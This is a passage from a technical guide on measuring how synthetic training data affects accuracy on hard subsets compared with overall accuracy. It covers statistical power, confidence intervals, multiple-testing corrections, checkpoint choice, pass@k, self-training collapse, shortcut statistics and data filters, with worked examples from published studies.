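These figures are slightly optimistic for five runs, because the formula treats σ as known. Detecting a change of a given size takes about 40 times as many runs on HANS as on MultiNLI, so an experiment with plenty of runs for overall accuracy can still have far too few for the hard subset.

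A similar formula gives the number of independent test items for a paired comparison of two models, where *f* is the share of items that flip:

Items = (1.96 + *z*)² × *f*/Δ²

An evaluator needs about 870 items to detect a change of 3 points with 80% power when 10% of the items flip. Miller arrives at a similar figure, 969, in a worked example with slightly different assumptions. If the items come from templates, the evaluator should multiply the number by the design effect. Adding items does not remove the variation between seeds, so an experiment needs enough seeds as well as enough items.

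### A worked case

In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) enlarged MultiNLI with synthetic examples that they had filtered to weaken known shortcuts. They trained BERT five times on the original data and five times on the enlarged set. Average accuracy on HANS rose from 54.36% (standard deviation 2.56) to 62.57% (standard deviation 5.91), a gain of 8.2 points.

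The standard error of the gain is √(2.56²/5 + 5.91²/5), or 2.9 points. With only five runs per arm and unequal standard deviations, Welch's method gives a 95% interval that extends about 2.5 standard errors each way instead of the usual 1.96. The gain is 8.2 ± 7.2 points, or roughly 1 to 15. The improvement is probably real, but it could be small or very large.

MultiNLI accuracy also rose, from 83.87% to 84.72% on the development set, so the gap between MultiNLI and HANS narrowed by 7.4 points, slightly less than the rise in HANS accuracy. If MultiNLI accuracy varied as little between runs as Zhou and colleagues found, that variation adds almost no uncertainty, and the 95% interval for the narrowing is about 0 to 15 points. The evidence that the gap narrowed is therefore slightly weaker than the evidence that HANS accuracy rose.

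Wu and colleagues also trained two RoBERTa models five times on each dataset. The intervals here use the same method:

| Model | HANS, original data | HANS, with synthetic data | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 54.4% | 62.6% | 8.2 | 1.0 to 15.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 71.2% | 76.2% | 5.0 | 1.4 to 8.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 75.7% | 78.7% | 2.9 | −0.8 to 6.7 |

The gain seems to shrink as the models get stronger, but the intervals are too wide to confirm this. All three models improved, which is encouraging, but the results aren't independent because the models shared the same synthetic training examples and the same test. The intervals include variation between training runs but not between synthetic sets. Training the generator and producing the examples took about 59 hours on one GPU for each dataset, which helps explain why researchers seldom repeat this step.

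### Setting the threshold in advance

An evaluator who decides what counts as a real change after seeing the results can choose a rule that gives the answer they prefer. Dobhal and Singh (2026), in *Concentration, Not Uncertainty*, set their rule before training models to find camouflaged animals. They would count a difference between two ways of choosing synthetic images as real only if it was more than twice the standard deviation across seeds and had the same sign for every seed.

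The main difference fell from 0.0050 on a scale from 0 to 1 with three seeds to 0.0024 with eight, well below the threshold of 0.0069. The standard deviation of each of the four arms was also larger with eight seeds, so the three-seed results had looked more stable than they were. Dobhal and Singh treated the eight-seed comparison as a separate experiment with its own threshold. If they had kept adding seeds to the first experiment until they liked the result, the threshold would have offered little protection against chance.

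Their threshold of two standard deviations becomes stricter as runs are added, so it could reject a real but modest change. The standard deviation between runs does not shrink with more runs, but the standard error of the difference does. The threshold equals about 2.4 standard errors with three seeds per arm and 4 with eight. A confidence interval for the difference avoids this problem.

An interval that includes zero does not show that the gap stayed the same. To show that, an evaluator can run an equivalence test, which checks whether the whole interval (usually a 90% one) lies within a margin set in advance. The margin is the smallest change that would matter in practice. Dobhal and Singh chose a margin of 0.005 after seeing their results, so they treated these tests as supplementary. With three seeds, none of their comparisons passed. With eight seeds, 5 of 16 passed, but their main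 comparison did not.

### Testing many subsets

If synthetic data has no effect on any of 20 independent subsets, the chance that at least one shows a significant change at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Two standard corrections for testing many subsets start by sorting the *p*-values from smallest to largest, where a *p*-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect.

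Holm's method compares the smallest of *k* *p*-values with 0.05/*k*, the next with 0.05/(*k* − 1), and so on, and stops at the first failure. It keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method compares the *p*-value in position *i* with 0.05 × *i*/*k* and accepts every result up to the last one that passes. It aims to keep the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results below 5%. For five hypothetical subsets:

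| *p*-value | Holm's limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.011 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.020 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

The first two results are significant under Holm's method, and the first four are significant under Benjamini–Hochberg. Holm's method suits a claim that synthetic data harmed a particular subset, where even one false alarm would be a serious error, while Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for subsets to examine more closely.

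The correction must include every subset that the evaluator tested, including those that showed no clear change. For this reason, *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies either method to all the comparisons at once. Each additional subset makes the limits stricter and real changes harder to detect. An evaluator can avoid much of this loss of sensitivity by using the hard subset fixed before training as the main test and treating the others as exploratory.

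## Following both scores through training and repeated generation

The comparisons so far have used each model at the end of training. But overall accuracy and hard-subset accuracy can peak at different times, so the gap depends partly on when training stops. An evaluator can follow both scores by testing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The same approach works for repeated generation, in which a model produces data, trains on it and then produces more.

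### Recording both scores

Every arm should have the same learning-rate schedule and checkpoints after the same numbers of weight updates, rather than the same numbers of passes over the data. Most schedules reduce the learning rate towards zero, so a checkpoint from the middle of a long run is not equivalent to the final model of a run half as long.

At each checkpoint, including the starting model, the evaluator uses the same settings to score the validation halves of the general test and the hard subset. Saving the answer to every item as well as the two totals is useful because it shows which items flipped between checkpoints and lets the evaluator rescore the answers if an audit later corrects a label.

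If training has several stages, each should end with a checkpoint. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared two lines of models that went through the same three stages and found that each line lost variety in its answers at a different stage. Testing only the final models would not have shown where the loss occurred.

### Four patterns

Each score can rise or fall between two checkpoints, which gives four patterns. Each has more than one possible explanation.

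| Overall | Hard subset | Possible explanations | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | The data teaches something specific to hard cases, or the hard subset is only rising with general ability | Compare hard-subset accuracy with the real-data control's at the same overall accuracy |
| Down | Down | Training is damaging the model's ability, or the model no longer answers in the required format | Count unusable answers and score the usable ones separately |
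| Up | Down | The model relies more on the heuristic, or it now favours one label everywhere | Look at items where the heuristic does not apply |
| Down | Up | The model has dropped a heuristic that works on most of the test, or it now favours a different label | Look at which ordinary items the model has started to get wrong |

Zhang and Pavlick predicted the third pattern and found it only for the model that started with 20,000 real examples. This pattern could come from a stronger lexical overlap heuristic or from a general preference for "entailment". MultiNLI pairs whose hypotheses contain words that are not in the premise can help distinguish the two, because the heuristic does not apply to them. If the model also answers "entailment" more often on these pairs, at least part of the change is a general preference. In the fourth pattern, a model that had dropped the heuristic would make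 new errors mainly on entailment pairs with high word overlap, while a model that had generally shifted away from "entailment" would make them on entailment pairs of every kind.

Both scores can fall even when the training data comes from the same task. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes models whose accuracy rose and then collapsed as they kept training on their own answers to a fixed set of questions. It also cites earlier work in which models learned to ignore the question and give a fixed answer. An evaluator could detect that failure by counting the different answers the model gives.

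### How closely the scores move together

Developers usually choose a checkpoint by its accuracy on a general validation set, which assumes that the best checkpoint there is also good elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues tested this assumption on the inference datasets whose variation between seeds they had measured. For test sets *i* and *j*, they calculated

Corr(*i*, *j*) = (1/|*S*|) × Σ Spearman[(*aᵢ*(1, *s*), …, *aᵢ*(*T*, *s*)), (*aⱼ*(1, *s*), …, *aⱼ*(*T*, *s*))]

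where *aᵢ*(*t*, *s*) is the accuracy on test set *i* of checkpoint *t* from the run with seed *s*, *T* is the number of checkpoints, and the sum covers every seed in the set *S*. Spearman's correlation is 1 if both tests rank the checkpoints in the same order and about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

Scores on SNLI and the two MultiNLI validation sets correlated above 0.95 with one another. They correlated much less with scores on the challenge sets, especially the numerical stress test and a similar test of word overlap. Neighbouring checkpoints of one run could score very differently on the numerical test while the MultiNLI curve stayed smooth.

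The high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because accuracy on every standard set climbs steeply early in training. This pushes the correlation towards 1 even if the tests rank the last few checkpoints differently. The low correlations could arise because the scores follow different trends, or because swings in accuracy on related items obscure similar ones. In either case, general validation accuracy is a poor guide to the best checkpoint for the hard subset.

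### Choosing a checkpoint

In this invented example, the two validation scores peak at different times:

| Checkpoint | Updates | Overall accuracy | Hard-subset accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 78.0% | 44% | 34.0 points |
| B | 2,000 | 82.5% | 55% | 27.5 points |
| C | 3,000 | 83.6% | 58% | 25.6 points |
| D | 4,000 | 84.0% | 49% | 35.0 points |
| E | 5,000 | 84.3% | 41% | 43.3 points |

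Choosing by overall accuracy gives checkpoint E, which has the lowest hard-subset accuracy of the five. A better rule uses a separate hard validation set:

1. Find the highest overall validation accuracy.
2. Keep every checkpoint within a margin of it, such as 1 point, that the evaluator set before training.
3. Average each remaining checkpoint's hard validation accuracy with that of its neighbours, so that one lucky score does not decide the choice, and take the highest average.
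4. Score only the chosen checkpoint on the two test halves.

C, D and E fall within the margin. Their averages are 54%, 49% and 45%, so the rule selects C. C's overall accuracy is 0.7 points lower than E's, but its accuracy on the hard subset is 17 points higher. This gain will probably be smaller on the test half because of regression to the mean.

Zhou and colleagues tried something similar, using 80% of each challenge set to choose checkpoints and the other 20% to test them. Compared with choosing checkpoints on MultiNLI, this raised BERT's average accuracy from 61.6% to 64.3% on HANS and from 41.1% to 48.2% on the numerical test. It made almost no difference on SNLI-hard (80.9% to 81.0%), where items vary more in wording. Variation between seeds on HANS barely changed, so repeated runs are still needed. If items from the same template appeared in both parts of the split, some of the gains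 may be specific to those templates.

The evaluator should report the final checkpoint as well as the selected one. The selected checkpoint shows what a developer with labelled hard examples could achieve, while the final one shows the effect of the data when those examples aren't used to choose a checkpoint.

### Training on a model's own correct solutions

Checkpoints can also show which training examples are hard to learn. For each example, Lago and colleagues averaged the probability that a model assigned to the correct label during training, and counted how often the model predicted that label. In sentiment and emotion classification, most of the synthetic datasets were easier to learn than the human-written one. In parsing, where the generators often produced malformed sentence structures, the synthetic examples were harder.

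In mathematics and programming, a common way of making synthetic data favours easy examples more directly. A model attempts each question several times, a program checks the final answers or runs the code, and only correct solutions enter the training set. Suppose the model makes four attempts at each of two questions:

| Chance of success per attempt | Expected correct solutions | Share of training solutions | Chance of no correct solution |
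|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.6 | 95% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 0.2 | 5% | 81% |

About four in five questions like the second one would disappear from the training data. With 64 attempts, only 4% would disappear, but these questions would still supply only about 5% of the solutions, because making more attempts doesn't change their share.

*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found this imbalance in MetaMathQA, a popular synthetic training set. Part of MetaMathQA consists of new solutions to problems from MATH, which contains competition problems at five difficulty levels. The hardest level had the most problems in MATH's original training set, but 51.1% of those problems had no synthetic solution, and the level accounted for only 10.5% of the synthetic solutions.

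They then used a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model to build training sets of about 590,000 examples from MATH and GSM8K, a set of easier school problems. The standard version made the same number of attempts at every problem. A uniform version aimed for 40 correct solutions to each. A weighted version made the number of correct solutions proportional to how often the generator failed, up to 192 for the hardest problems. Because the sets were about the same size, differences in the results should come from the balance of difficulty:

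| Task model | MATH, standard | MATH, weighted | GSM8K, standard | GSM8K, weighted | Narrowing of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 38.7% | 45.5% | 82.3% | 81.1% | 8.0 points |
| Llama3-8B | 39.7% | 46.6% | 81.7% | 81.1% | 7.5 points |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 53.0% | 53.6% | 88.2% | 86.8% | 2.0 points |
| Llama3-70B | 53.1% | 56.1% | 90.3% | 89.6% | 3.7 points |

For the two smaller general models, most of the narrowing came from higher MATH scores. For DeepSeekMath-7B, 1.4 of the 2.0 points came from a lower GSM8K score. Tong and colleagues suggest that the stronger models had little left to learn from these problems. The uniform version also raised MATH accuracy for the two smaller models, by 4.8 and 5.6 points, and slightly raised their GSM8K scores.

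When the researchers made sure that every problem in the standard set had at least one correct synthetic solution, MATH accuracy barely changed, so covering each hard problem once was not enough. Generating many solutions to hard problems takes a lot of computing, however. The researchers sampled about 150 million solutions in total, which took the equivalent of roughly 160 days on one A100 GPU.

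### One attempt and many attempts

A model that solves a question with probability *p* on each attempt solves it at least once in *k* independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The average over all questions is called pass@*k*, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. When *k* is large, the model solves almost every easy question at least once, so changes in pass@*k* come mainly from hard questions. In an invented test with equal numbers of two kinds of question, the two measures can move in opposite directions:

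| | Success per attempt, easier half | Success per attempt, harder half | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 5% | 32.5% | 98% |
| After training | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 53% |

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, saw this happen over successive checkpoints. They trained small language models for ten passes over 30,000 reworded mathematics problems. Pass@1 kept improving, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier. They explain the difference with an upper limit on pass@*k*:

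Average pass@*k* ≤ 1 − [(average error rate)² + variance of *p*]^(*k*/2)

Training lowered the average error rate, but it also pushed *p* towards 0 on some questions and towards 1 on others, which increased the variance. Averaging the weights of an early and a late checkpoint improved both measures, which no single checkpoint could do. With a larger model and more general training data, pass@*k* did not fall, but its growth slowed.

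The same question arises in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts questions and training makes its correct attempts more likely. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on competition mathematics with three seeds:

| | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
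| Starting model | 10.2% | 22.4% | 39.2% | 57.8% | 69.1% |
| Trained model | 25.1% | 36.8% | 49.6% | 60.8% | 68.3% |

The drop in pass@256 is about the size of the standard deviation between seeds, so on its own it is weak evidence of harm. But Zhou also found that pass@256 fell by 39 points on "boundary" questions, which the starting model solved on fewer than 10% of attempts but had more than a 40% chance of solving at least once in 256 attempts. The exact size of this loss is uncertain because the paper lists 654 lost boundary questions but only 201 lost questions of all kinds, which cannot both be counts from the same set.

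Zhou's explanation is that the model rarely produces a correct solution to these questions during training. It made eight attempts at a time, so if it solves a question 1% of the time, all eight attempts fail 92% of the time, and the training method then gets no direct signal from that question. Meanwhile, updates from other questions can make the correct solution even rarer. *POPE* (2026) describes a similar loop, in which a model keeps improving on easy problems while learning stalls on those it almost never solves.

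One of Zhou's comparisons shows why intermediate checkpoints matter. Pass@1 was 25.0% after both 300 and 1,000 updates, but between those checkpoints pass@256 fell from 70.2% to 68.4%, and the loss on boundary questions grew from 16 points to 39. A developer who looked only at pass@1 would have had no reason to prefer the earlier checkpoint. This comparison comes from a single run.

Researchers disagree about how common such losses are. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found no consistent loss in models trained with reinforcement learning, and gains in pass@1 generally came with gains in pass@5 and pass@10. Zhou's results do not contradict this, since they also show pass@*k* rising for up to 64 attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a fall in pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, but the test had only 30 problems, so the difference is one problem. *What Outcome RL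 Buys* (2026) cites work in which prolonged training increased the number of problems a model could solve.

A direct way to settle the matter for a given model is to sort the questions into four groups, as *Flat-RLVR* (2026) does: those that both the starting and trained models can solve, only the starting model can, only the trained model can, and neither can. *Flat-RLVR* counts a question as solvable if the model succeeds at least once in 256 attempts. A question with a success rate of 1 in 256 has a 37% chance of yielding no success in that many attempts, so some questions will seem forgotten or newly learned by luck even if nothing has changed. Running the starting model twice and comparing the results would show how many.

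Better accuracy on one attempt still helps people who use a single answer. *Progress or Regress?* (2024) looked at questions that models began to answer correctly after several rounds of training on their own output. The first-round model could already solve nearly all of them given enough attempts, so the later rounds had made the models more reliable on these questions but hardly extended the range of what they could solve.

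The variety of the training solutions may matter more than their number. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems that it had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. Before training, it solved 21.9% of them within 64 attempts. Training on correct solutions from four ordinary attempts per problem lowered this to 19.8%, and training on those from 64 attempts per problem brought it only to 21.5%. When the model instead produced its training solutions by planning several different approaches and writing one solution for each, four attempts per problem raised the figure to about 30%.

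Training only on the incorrect solutions from these varied approaches still gave 26% to 29%, more than training on correct solutions from ordinary attempts. Choosing problems based on the starting model's failures can make every trained model look better than it by comparison, so comparisons between trained models are more reliable.

### Repeated rounds

If a model trains on its own correct solutions and then generates new ones, the imbalance between easy and hard questions can grow. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, derive a lower bound on accuracy after each round. Without its small correction terms, the bound is

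Next accuracy ≥ 1 − *a*/√(current accuracy)

where *a* gets smaller as the number of questions grows. If *a* is 0.2, a model that starts at 10% is guaranteed at least 37% after one round, 67% after two and 76% after three, and the guarantee levels off at about 77%. From a start of 3%, the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. The threshold is about 4.4%. A model could therefore have a guarantee of improvement on an ordinary set of questions and none on a hard one. This is a limit on what the theory can promise, not a prediction that the hard set will fail to improve.

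Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, ran this process on four models. The first round used human-written solutions. In each of three later rounds, the current model made eight attempts at every question, and the researchers trained the original pretrained model again on the correct ones. The first round therefore serves as a real-data control:

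| Model | GSM8K, human solutions | GSM8K, own solutions | MATH, human solutions | MATH, own solutions | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 31.3% | 33.1% | 4.5% | 5.9% | +0.5 points |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 60.7% | 68.9% | 28.7% | 31.1% | +5.8 points |
| Llama3-8B | 57.5% | 59.1% | 15.0% | 11.7% | +4.9 points |
| Mistral-7B | 45.0% | 40.6% | 8.7% | 7.1% | −2.8 points |

Three of the four patterns appear here. Both scores rose for two models, both fell for Mistral-7B, and Llama3-8B improved on GSM8K, the easier test, but got worse on MATH, the harder one. The gap closed only for Mistral-7B, whose GSM8K score fell further than its MATH score. The table doesn't report variation between seeds, so the smaller changes may be noise.

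Ding and colleagues attribute the limited progress to "tail narrowing", the gradual loss of rare and difficult examples. The self-generated solutions were shorter than the human ones, had more predictable wording and included a smaller share of difficult problems. But this explanation is incomplete, because when Llama3-8B made up to 128 attempts at difficult questions, the share with a correct solution rose from 69% to 89%, yet its MATH score fell further, from 14.4% with up to 64 attempts to 9.7%.

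### Model collapse and real data

Filtering by correctness adds outside information because the answer key does not come from the model. Without this check, repeated training on generated data can cause model collapse, a progressive loss of quality and variety that affects rare cases first. Zhang and Pavlick cite experiments by Shumailov and colleagues in which language models deteriorated after repeated training on generated text, and a statistical analysis by Seddik and colleagues in which the rare parts of the original distribution disappeared.

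Chance alone can produce this loss. Suppose one example in 1,000 belongs to a rare type, and each generation trains on 1,000 examples from the previous model. Even if every model reproduces the proportions in its training data perfectly, the first synthetic set has a 37% chance of containing no example of the rare type. Once the type is missing, later models cannot recover it from the data. The chance that it has disappeared rises to 73% by the fifth generation. A type that makes up 10% of the data is almost certain to survive that long.

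Generators also tend to favour likely outputs, which speeds up the loss. Ding and colleagues illustrate this with a bell curve whose variance shrinks by a constant factor each time it is sampled. If each generation keeps 90% of the variance, after ten generations the share of examples more than two original standard deviations from the mean falls from 4.6% to 0.07%, and the share within one rises from 68% to 91%. A general test made up mostly of typical examples might show no harm by then, while a hard subset from the tails would have almost no similar examples left in the training data.

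Keeping real data in every generation limits the loss. Suppose each generator reproduces hard cases at only 80% of their rate in its training data. If real examples make up a fraction *r* of every training set, the rate of hard cases in the training data settles at this share of their original rate:

*r* / [1 − 0.8(1 − *r*)]

With no real data, the rate falls to 11% of the original after ten generations and continues towards zero. With 10% real data, it settles at 36%, and with 50%, at 83%. A constant supply of real data therefore stops the decline but does not fully restore the hard cases.

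Real examples may help more if they cover the cases that the generator misses. In another experiment, Ding and colleagues added a human-written solution for every question the model had failed in all its attempts. All four models became more accurate than with ordinary self-training, and both the early declines and the later plateau shrank. They measured the effect on GSM8K, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from hard questions. To find out, an evaluator could repeat the experiment with a comparison arm that adds the same number of human solutions to randomly chosen questions, and score the same hard subset after every round.

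## Finding out why the gap widened

A comparison between arms can show that synthetic data widened the gap, but not what a developer should change. The generator may have copied a shortcut from its own training data, or a quality filter may have removed the hard examples. The generator may be unable to produce hard cases at all, or it may imitate small groups less accurately than large ones. Some of the apparent loss may also come from the test's labels. Several of these causes can occur together, and they need different fixes. Most of the tests for them need only the synthetic data and saved predictions, so they take much less compute than another round of training.

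### A copied or strengthened shortcut

A shortcut enters a training set as a correlation between a simple feature and a label. Researchers measure such correlations with the z-statistic, using a framework from *Competency Problems* (2021). The framework assumes that no simple feature should reveal the label by itself. For a feature *x* and a label *l*,

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*)

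where *n* is the number of examples with the feature, *p̂* is the share of them that have the label, and *p*₀ is the share we would expect if the feature revealed nothing. With three labels, *p*₀ is 1/3. The z-statistic is the number of standard errors between the observed share and the expected one.

Zhang and Pavlick counted the pairs with full lexical overlap, where every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, in MultiNLI and in their generator's output. The last two rows follow from their counts:

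| Pairs with full lexical overlap | MultiNLI | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "entailment" | 2,139 | 24,360 |
| Labelled "neutral" | 69 | 690 |
| Labelled "contradiction" | 172 | 1,504 |
| Share labelled "entailment" | 89.9% | 91.7% |
| z-statistic for "entailment" | 58.5 | 201.9 |

The z-statistic more than triples, although the share rises by less than 2 points. For a given share, *z* grows with the square root of *n*, and the synthetic data has 11 times as many overlapping pairs. A random sample of 2,380 of those pairs, the number in MultiNLI, would have a z-statistic of about 60. The z-statistic is useful for ranking features within one dataset, but evaluators comparing datasets of different sizes should also look at the shares.

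The rise in the share is about three standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance. But part of it comes from the label proportions, because the generator produced more entailment pairs than neutral or contradiction pairs. Zhang and Pavlick balanced the labels before training, which lowers the expected share to 91.4%. Their largest training sets, with 73,080 examples, would on average have contained roughly these numbers of overlapping pairs:

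| Training set | Pairs that support the heuristic | Pairs that contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 399 | 45 |
| Synthetic | 939 | 88 |

The synthetic set has more than twice as many pairs that support the heuristic as the original data, and almost twice as many that contradict it, even though the generator was trained on very few counterexamples. Zhang and Pavlick describe the correlation as only slightly stronger than in the original data. Based on these counts, a strengthened shortcut is a weak explanation for the synthetic arm's lower HANS scores.

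However, the counts are reliable only if the generator's labels are correct. If the generator wrongly labels an overlapping pair "entailment", the pair counts as support for the heuristic when it is actually a counterexample. An evaluator can check for such errors by asking people to relabel a few hundred overlapping pairs from each source without seeing the original labels. If the "entailment" label is wrong much more often for the synthetic pairs, the synthetic data teaches the shortcut more strongly than the counts suggest.

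Generating more data in the same way does not remove a shortcut. *Competency Problems* models a biased dataset as the result of rejecting some examples. Suppose two labels are equally common among examples with some feature, and whoever builds the dataset rejects a share *r* of those with one label. The other label then makes up 1/(2 − *r*) of the remaining examples with that feature. If *r* is 0.8, this share is 83%, however many examples the dataset contains.

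Wu and colleagues enlarged natural language inference datasets with synthetic pairs and built a filter to reduce bias in them. The filter tracks features such as single words, hypothesis length, lexical overlap and the predictions of a hypothesis-only model. It builds a dataset in batches. Before each batch, it uses z-statistics to find the features most strongly associated with each label, then rejects new examples that combine one of those features with its label. It rejected around 85% of the output of a generator trained on SNLI. Wu and colleagues conclude that the generator had learned SNLI's biases and that adding its unfiltered output would strengthen them.

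The filter always treats the highest-ranked features as biased, so it rejects human-written pairs too. The 85% therefore does not show that the synthetic pairs were more biased than SNLI. Running the filter on equal numbers of real and synthetic pairs would be a fairer comparison.

An evaluator can confirm that a shortcut caused the wider gap by changing only the shortcut. A second synthetic arm would draw the same number of examples from the same pool, with the same label proportions, but these would be selected so that overlap is only as common under each label as it is in the real data. If this arm's gap falls back to that of the real-data control, the extra overlap was responsible.

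### Filters that discard hard examples

Generators make mistakes, so developers often keep only the examples that a second model accepts or labels with high confidence. A model tends to give low confidence to wrong labels, but also to correct labels on hard examples.

In *FLAMES*, Seegmiller, Mehta and colleagues (2025) compared six strategies for controlling the quality of 150,000 synthetic mathematics problems. Some use a model to judge whether a problem is solvable, and others check whether several solutions reach the same answer. The researchers warn that such filters may also remove legitimate problems, especially harder ones. If half the problems in a pool were hard, a filter that accepted 80% of the easy problems and 40% of the hard ones would reduce the hard problems' share to a third.

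A filter can widen the gap by removing hard examples, but it may also do so just by making the training set smaller. When Seegmiller and colleagues kept only the synthetic problems on which three generated solutions agreed, the trained model lost 4.7 points on MATH and 1.9 on the easier GSM8K, but the losses largely disappeared when they compared training sets of equal size.

A filter can also rely on the same shortcut as the task model. Wu and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on the original inference data and discarded synthetic pairs when the model gave their labels a low probability. They found that the discarded pairs generally had ungrammatical text or wrong labels, so this filter seems to have worked largely as intended. A weaker model such as BERT, which does worse on HANS, could do much more harm. BERT answered "entailment" for roughly 93% of the HANS pairs where the heuristics fail.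 As a filter with a 50% threshold, it would discard most correctly labelled pairs of this kind and keep nearly all the pairs where the heuristics succeed.

Comparing a filter's pass rates across groups fails as an audit if the group labels depend on the same uncertain estimates as the filter. Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026) ran into this problem in *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, which used real photographs, mostly from solar construction sites. Their software estimates the positions of each worker's joints and discards the worker if the estimates are too uncertain. Kneeling and bending workers seemed to pass at 0.32 times the rate of others, but the software had used the same joint estimates to label their poses. When the researchers added similar noise to poses they trusted, the software labelled a similar share of them as kneeling or bending.

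They then identified these poses in four other ways:

| How they identified kneeling and bending workers | Pass rate relative to other workers |
|---|---|
| Shape of the box around the person | 0.26 |
| Vertical extent of the estimated skeleton | 0.43–0.47 |
| Image classifier | 0.50 |
| Estimated joints, aligned to the surrounding scene | 0.66 |

All four methods suggest that the filter removes more of the rare poses, and two of them, the box and the image classifier, do not use the joints. But nobody had checked how accurate the four methods were on rejected workers, and a wide box can also mean that something hides part of the person. The researchers also varied the filter's two thresholds. Accepting less certain joints narrowed the difference in pass rates, while changing the required detection confidence had much less effect, so the limit on joint uncertainty was probably the main cause.

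Some filters avoid the problem by selecting within groups. *Towards Label-Free Biological Reasoning Synthetic Dataset Creation via Uncertainty Filtering* (2025) compared keeping the least uncertain 10% of all examples with keeping the least uncertain 10% of each class. The first method under-represented minority classes, because uncertainty isn't comparable between classes. *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* describes a filter that keeps the best 75% of each group's images, which preserves the groups' proportions. The filter raised worst-group accuracy by about 3 points over random selection on each of three datasets.

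Filtering can even help difficult classes most. *Geometric Filtering of LLM-Generated Samples for Few-Shot Text Classification* (2026) selects examples by distance instead of confidence. The hardest classes gained 10.4 points in F1 and the easiest gained 0.6, but the relation between difficulty and gain was not statistically significant across the 13 classes.

The most direct test is to run the filter on real examples with trusted labels, taken from the validation halves of the general test and the hard subset. If the filter accepts 90% of ordinary examples and 50% of hard ones, it is discarding good hard examples. Comparing a filtered arm with a randomly selected arm of the same size then shows whether discarding them affects the gap.

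### Cases that the generator does not produce

A filter can only keep examples that the generator made. According to *CasualSynth* (2026), language models asked to write up specified cases fail more often when the cases are rare or counter-intuitive. Discarding the failures therefore removes rare events from the data, even if every rejection is correct.

Image generators have a similar problem. Waterbirds is a set of bird photographs in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so waterbirds on land are a natural hard subset. *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* reports that Stable Diffusion often produced a water background when prompted for a waterbird on land.

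If an image generator doesn't always produce the requested background, a dataset can be unbalanced even when its records look balanced. Suppose a developer requests 1,000 images of waterbirds on water and 1,000 on land, but 400 of the land images show water instead. According to the records, half of the waterbirds are on water, but the true figure is 70%. The classifier can then learn to use the background to identify the bird, which is the shortcut the balanced data was meant to remove.

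A generator can also produce images of the right group that vary too little. The same researchers fine-tuned a separate generator on each group in a collection of face photographs. The generated pictures of young girls covered a narrow range of ages and demographics, and a classifier trained with the generators' images had a worst-group accuracy of 57.9%, compared with 74.3% for ordinary training without synthetic images. When the researchers split each group into clusters of similar faces and fine-tuned a generator on each cluster, the pictures became more varied and worst-group accuracy rose to 76.0%.

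A better generator does not necessarily solve these problems. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (*When Pretty Isn't Useful*, 2026) made training images for 200 ImageNet classes with 13 text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025. They trained classifiers only on the synthetic images and tested them on real ones. When the prompts contained only the class name, newer generators tended to produce worse training data, even though they followed prompts more closely. A smaller experiment on locating objects showed the same trend. Average precision, a score out of 100, was 20.2 with real training images, 11.9 with images from a 2022 generator and 3.1 with images from a 2025 one.

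To find out why, they used two measures of how synthetic images relate to real ones in a space where similar images lie close together:

- Density measures how many synthetic images fall in the neighbourhoods around real images.
- Coverage is the share of real images with at least one synthetic image in their neighbourhood.

Many of the generators that made poor training data had high density and low coverage, meaning they produced many versions of a few typical pictures. Using another model's detailed descriptions of real photographs as prompts increased coverage and improved the classifiers. But if the photographs include no hard cases, the descriptions won't either.

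The generators also distorted fine detail, so missing variety is only part of the explanation. Adamkiewicz and colleagues isolated part of this effect by passing real photographs through the component that many generators use to compress and reconstruct images. The reconstructed photographs still included every rare case, but a classifier trained on them scored 70.5% instead of 73.0%. When the classifiers could use only fine detail, the score fell from 51.6% to 37.6%. An evaluator could likewise train a classifier on reconstructed photographs and measure its accuracy on the hard subset, where a large drop would point to lost detail instead of missing cases.

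Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured overall accuracy, so their results do not show that newer generators widen the gap. The decline also may not occur when models train on real and synthetic images together. In *Let Training Guide Selection*, Wu, Lakdawala and colleagues (2026) added synthetic images to a set of small photographs. Accuracy rose from 76.0% to 80.3% with images from a 2024 generator, and to 79.5% with images from an older version of Stable Diffusion.

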